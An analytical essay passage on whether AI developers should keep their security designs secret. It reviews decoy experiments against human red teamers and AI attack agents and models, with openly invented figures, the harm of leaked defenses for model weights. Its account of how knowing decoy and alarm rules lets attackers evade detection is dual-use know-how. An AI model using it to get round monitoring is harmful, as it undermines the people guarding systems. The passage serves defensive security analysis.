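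The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screens, and asked the testers to report what they found. As one measure, they counted attempts to use EternalBlue, the leaked American exploit, against real machines deliberately left vulnerable.

| Group | Testers | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | Successful exploits reported, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
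| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Testers facing decoys reported far fewer successes. Decoys appeared in 52 percent of their commands that named a specific machine. Every one of these testers set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. A real defender could have used that alarm to start looking for the intruder.

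The warning did not make the decoys less effective. Warned testers touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they were looking for the deception. They also set off more alarms in total. Only half as many tried to log in to a decoy (11, compared with 22), possibly because some had learned to avoid them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reject that explanation because the warned testers kept setting off alarms all day. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

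Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, but some testers blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. One complained of a network "filled with deception" after a day of attacking only real machines.

Some of the other results are less certain. The researchers found evidence of stolen files for 13 testers without decoys and six with them. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, although they call it significant in their discussion. They also made many comparisons and left out the ones that showed no significant effect, so a few of the reported effects may be due to chance.

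The bigger problem is that red teamers with one day are a poor substitute for a state group with a year. More than half of them said their usual jobs took a week or longer. An intruder who watches quietly for months might notice that nobody uses certain machines. The testers also had no reason to fear getting caught, and no defenders were responding to the alarms. A real intruder might move more carefully and avoid some decoys, but defenders could also throw the intruder out after the first alarm.

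### How much an attacker has to know to beat a decoy

The warned testers knew only that the network might contain deception. A leak could reveal much more, and an earlier experiment gives some idea of the effect. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes four tests, about six months apart, in which the same three-person red team attacked a working research network.

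In the first test, the team did not know about the decoys and aimed 83 percent of its exploits at them, though they made up only 19 percent of the machines. When exploits failed, the team blamed its typing or its tools. In the second test, the team knew there were decoys but still couldn't pick them out. In the third, the researchers told the team about decoys that did not exist, and the team confidently identified several real machines as fake.

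For the fourth test, the researchers gave the attackers the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The attackers still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what set off an alarm and avoided detection. To do this, they had to use slower, older methods and stop sending packets on the network. The sample was only three people, who had already attacked the same network three times. Ferguson-Walter, who leads the National Security Agency's research on deception for cyber defense, also has some stake in the method.

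Even so, the two experiments suggest that a leak does more harm the more detailed it is. If attackers learn only that decoys exist, the decoys work as well as before. If they learn how the decoys work, they can avoid the alarms but have to slow down. Neither experiment gave attackers a list of the decoys, but such a list would presumably make the decoys useless until the defender moved them.

Attackers now also use AI agents, which may not react to decoys as people do. *Perry* (2025) tested an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys. When three decoy arrangements were tested in ten trials each, it stole nothing and spent about 90 percent of its commands on fake resources. The difference in thefts is too small to prove much, and current models are far more capable. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested eight attack agents on a web application. A decoy that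 adapted its answers cut their success rate on the real target from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognized. That is encouraging for defenders, but *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a network that has decoys with an equally well-repaired one that doesn't. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from the repairs. An attacker could also use a leaked list of decoys more easily with an agent, by pasting it into the agent's instructions.

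### A calculation for model weights

The formula for added harm multiplies the number of attempts, the share of the material the attackers did not know, the rise in their chance of success, and the harm per success. The harm per success is very large for an AI developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state with stolen weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". Thieves could also remove the model's safeguards.

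Suppose a developer's whole security architecture leaks. All the figures are again invented and cover one year:

- **One state campaign:** 1 × 0.2 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 20
- **Weaker attackers:** 50 × 0.95 × 0.01 × 5 = 2.4

This example assumes that the state already knows 80 percent of the material. No public evidence shows that any state knows that much about an AI developer, so the assumption favors the argument that states already know what a leak would reveal. Weaker attackers know 5 percent and try 50 times as often, but when they succeed they get something like customer records, worth 5 units instead of 1,000. The state therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the added harm. Its share falls below the weaker attackers' only if it already knows about 98 percent of the material. In the earlier firewall example, the state's share was smaller once states knew more than 24 percent.

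The next table changes one of the state's figures at a time.

| Figure changed | Lower-harm case | State's added harm | Higher-harm case | State's added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share already known (80%) | 95% | 5 | 20% | 80 |
| Rise in chance of success (10 points) | 0.5 points | 1 | 20 points | 40 |
| Harm per success (1,000) | 200 | 4 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Campaigns (1) | An even chance of one | 10 | 3 | 60 |

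The rise in the chance of success makes the most difference here, a factor of 40, followed by the harm per success, though other ranges would give a different order. The developer also has the most control over this rise, because it depends on how well the defenses work against someone who has read the plans. The developer has little control over what foreign services know or how many campaigns they run.

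The figure for weaker attackers leaves out two risks. The first is that the leak could help them steal the weights themselves. If it raised their chance of success by just a hundredth of a percentage point per attempt, it would add 50 × 0.95 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 4.75 units, twice their original total. The second risk is an insider, who also counts as a weaker attacker. Suppose one disgruntled engineer has access to the weights but knows only half of the security design. If the leaked monitoring rules and other details raised the engineer's chance of success by five percentage points, the added harm would be 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 25 units, more than the state's 20.

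### "They have it anyway"

People draw two conclusions from the claim that states already have the material. One is that the developer may as well publish it, and the other is that the developer should build its defenses as if states had it. Only the second still makes sense if the claim turns out to be false.

With the figures above, publishing adds 100 units of harm if the state knew nothing, 50 if it knew half and none if it knew everything. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a hostile service has the complete, current plans and a 10 percent chance that it has nothing. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, four times the harm from weaker attackers. The developer would have to be about 98 percent sure for the state to stop being the larger concern. Nobody outside the service is likely to have such good information. The developer would need it for every capable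 service that might attack, and it couldn't take the plans back if it published them and turned out to be wrong.

Suppose the developer instead rebuilds its defenses so that full knowledge of the design raises a state's chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point.

| What the state knew before the leak | Added harm with the old defenses | Added harm with defenses built for exposure |
|---|---|---|
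| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Half | 50 | 0.5 |
| 98 percent | 2 | 0.02 |

The added harm is now at most 1 whatever the state knew, so the developer no longer needs to guess what it knew. If the state had the plans all along, the rebuilding was urgent because the old defenses were weaker than they looked.

The strongest objection to strict security is that it slows a developer's work. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that splitting up information as strictly as US intelligence programs do would make AI companies much less productive, and that engineers do not want to move to remote data centers in the desert. A developer that slows its research to guard against a spy who never comes loses time, and possibly its lead over a less careful rival. This is a reason to start with the parts that are hardest to change later, such as buildings and chips. It does not justify publishing details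 of the existing defenses, which would leave them in place but remove whatever protection their secrecy gave.

The second conclusion also has a limit, because some defenses, such as monitoring thresholds and lists of decoys, help only while attackers don't know them. Building for exposure means relying on such secrets as little as possible and preparing to replace them quickly. The developer should still protect them, since the decoy experiments show that such secrets can slow down professionals.

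Publishing a particular design can still be the right choice if the design works even when attackers know it, as RAND intends for its data center. The fact that attackers probably know a design already is a bad reason to publish it.

### Developers at SL3 and at SL5

SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and a state that makes stealing the weights a priority would probably defeat it with or without a leak. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which the company adopted for its more capable models, has similar limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard's list of covered attackers, which includes state programs only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so a state campaign aimed at Anthropic falls outside the standard.

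In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some might be working on parts of SL4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security still varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitments about it.

The invented figures below show how the loss could depend on the level of defense. In each case, the attackers in one state campaign already know 80 percent of the material, and the prize is worth 1,000 units.

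| Developer | State's chance of success, knowing none of the design | Knowing all of it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At SL3 | 70% | 75% | 10 |
| Partway from SL3 to SL5 | 20% | 45% | 50 |
| At SL5 | 2% | 3% | 2 |

A developer with mid-level security loses the most, because its defenses can stop many campaigns but some of those defenses depend on the attacker not knowing about them. At SL3, a state gains less from a leak because it would probably succeed anyway. The main danger from a leak at that level may come from criminals and insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop.

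A developer that really meets SL3 should already be prepared for criminals who obtain its security documents. RAND's 2024 study requires defenders at that level to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying the system than its developers did. It also calls for two independent layers of security and for tests by an elite outside team that can read the design and the code. Such a test resembles an attack after a leak. If the team still can't reach the weights, the developer has some evidence that criminals with the same documents would fail too. If the team succeeds, the developer learns which gaps to close before anyone else sees the documents.

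At SL5, the added harm depends on what leaks. A leak of the general design should add almost nothing, since the developer chose defenses that work even when attackers know about them. A leak of a gap the developer knows about could undo much of the protection those defenses provide. If a state learned of an unguarded route from the leak and its chance of success rose from 2 to 30 percent, the added harm would be 0.28 × 1,000 = 280.

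Such a gap could also let more attackers try. If the leak lowers the capability needed for the theft from OC5 to OC4, the leading powers can attempt it far more often, and services that could never have attempted it can now consider it. Compared with other developers, one aiming for SL5 therefore risks the least by publishing its general approach and the most if its repair list leaks.

### Principles, designs and current settings

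A defense can become public at the level of its principle, its design, or its current settings. For example, the principle may be that two people must approve access to the weights. The design specifies which system collects the approvals and where it sits in the network. The current settings include the approvers' names and a temporary exception granted last week.

A developer loses very little by publishing its principles at either level of defense. Capable states could guess most of them, and customers, governments and other developers can use them to judge whether a company takes security seriously. A developer below SL3 takes a small risk if it announces that it has not yet introduced some basic control, because that would interest criminals.

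How much a developer loses by publishing a design depends more on the developer. A general design such as RAND's describes no existing building, so experts can criticize it without exposing anyone. A company's actual network design is riskier to publish because it shows where the company departed from the ideal. A developer at SL3 would do better to share its design only in confidence, with reviewers and testers, until its defenses no longer depend on secrecy. A developer at SL5 could publish more, as Apple has for its AI servers, but should first ask a red team to attack the system using the draft publication.

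Current settings should stay private at every level, because outsiders can do little to improve a list of decoys or a set of alarm thresholds, and attackers can use both immediately. Settings are also the easiest part to replace. After a leak, a developer that has practiced can move its decoys, change its thresholds and rotate its approvers within days. It should close the exposed gaps first, because an attacker can use those without understanding the rest of the plans.
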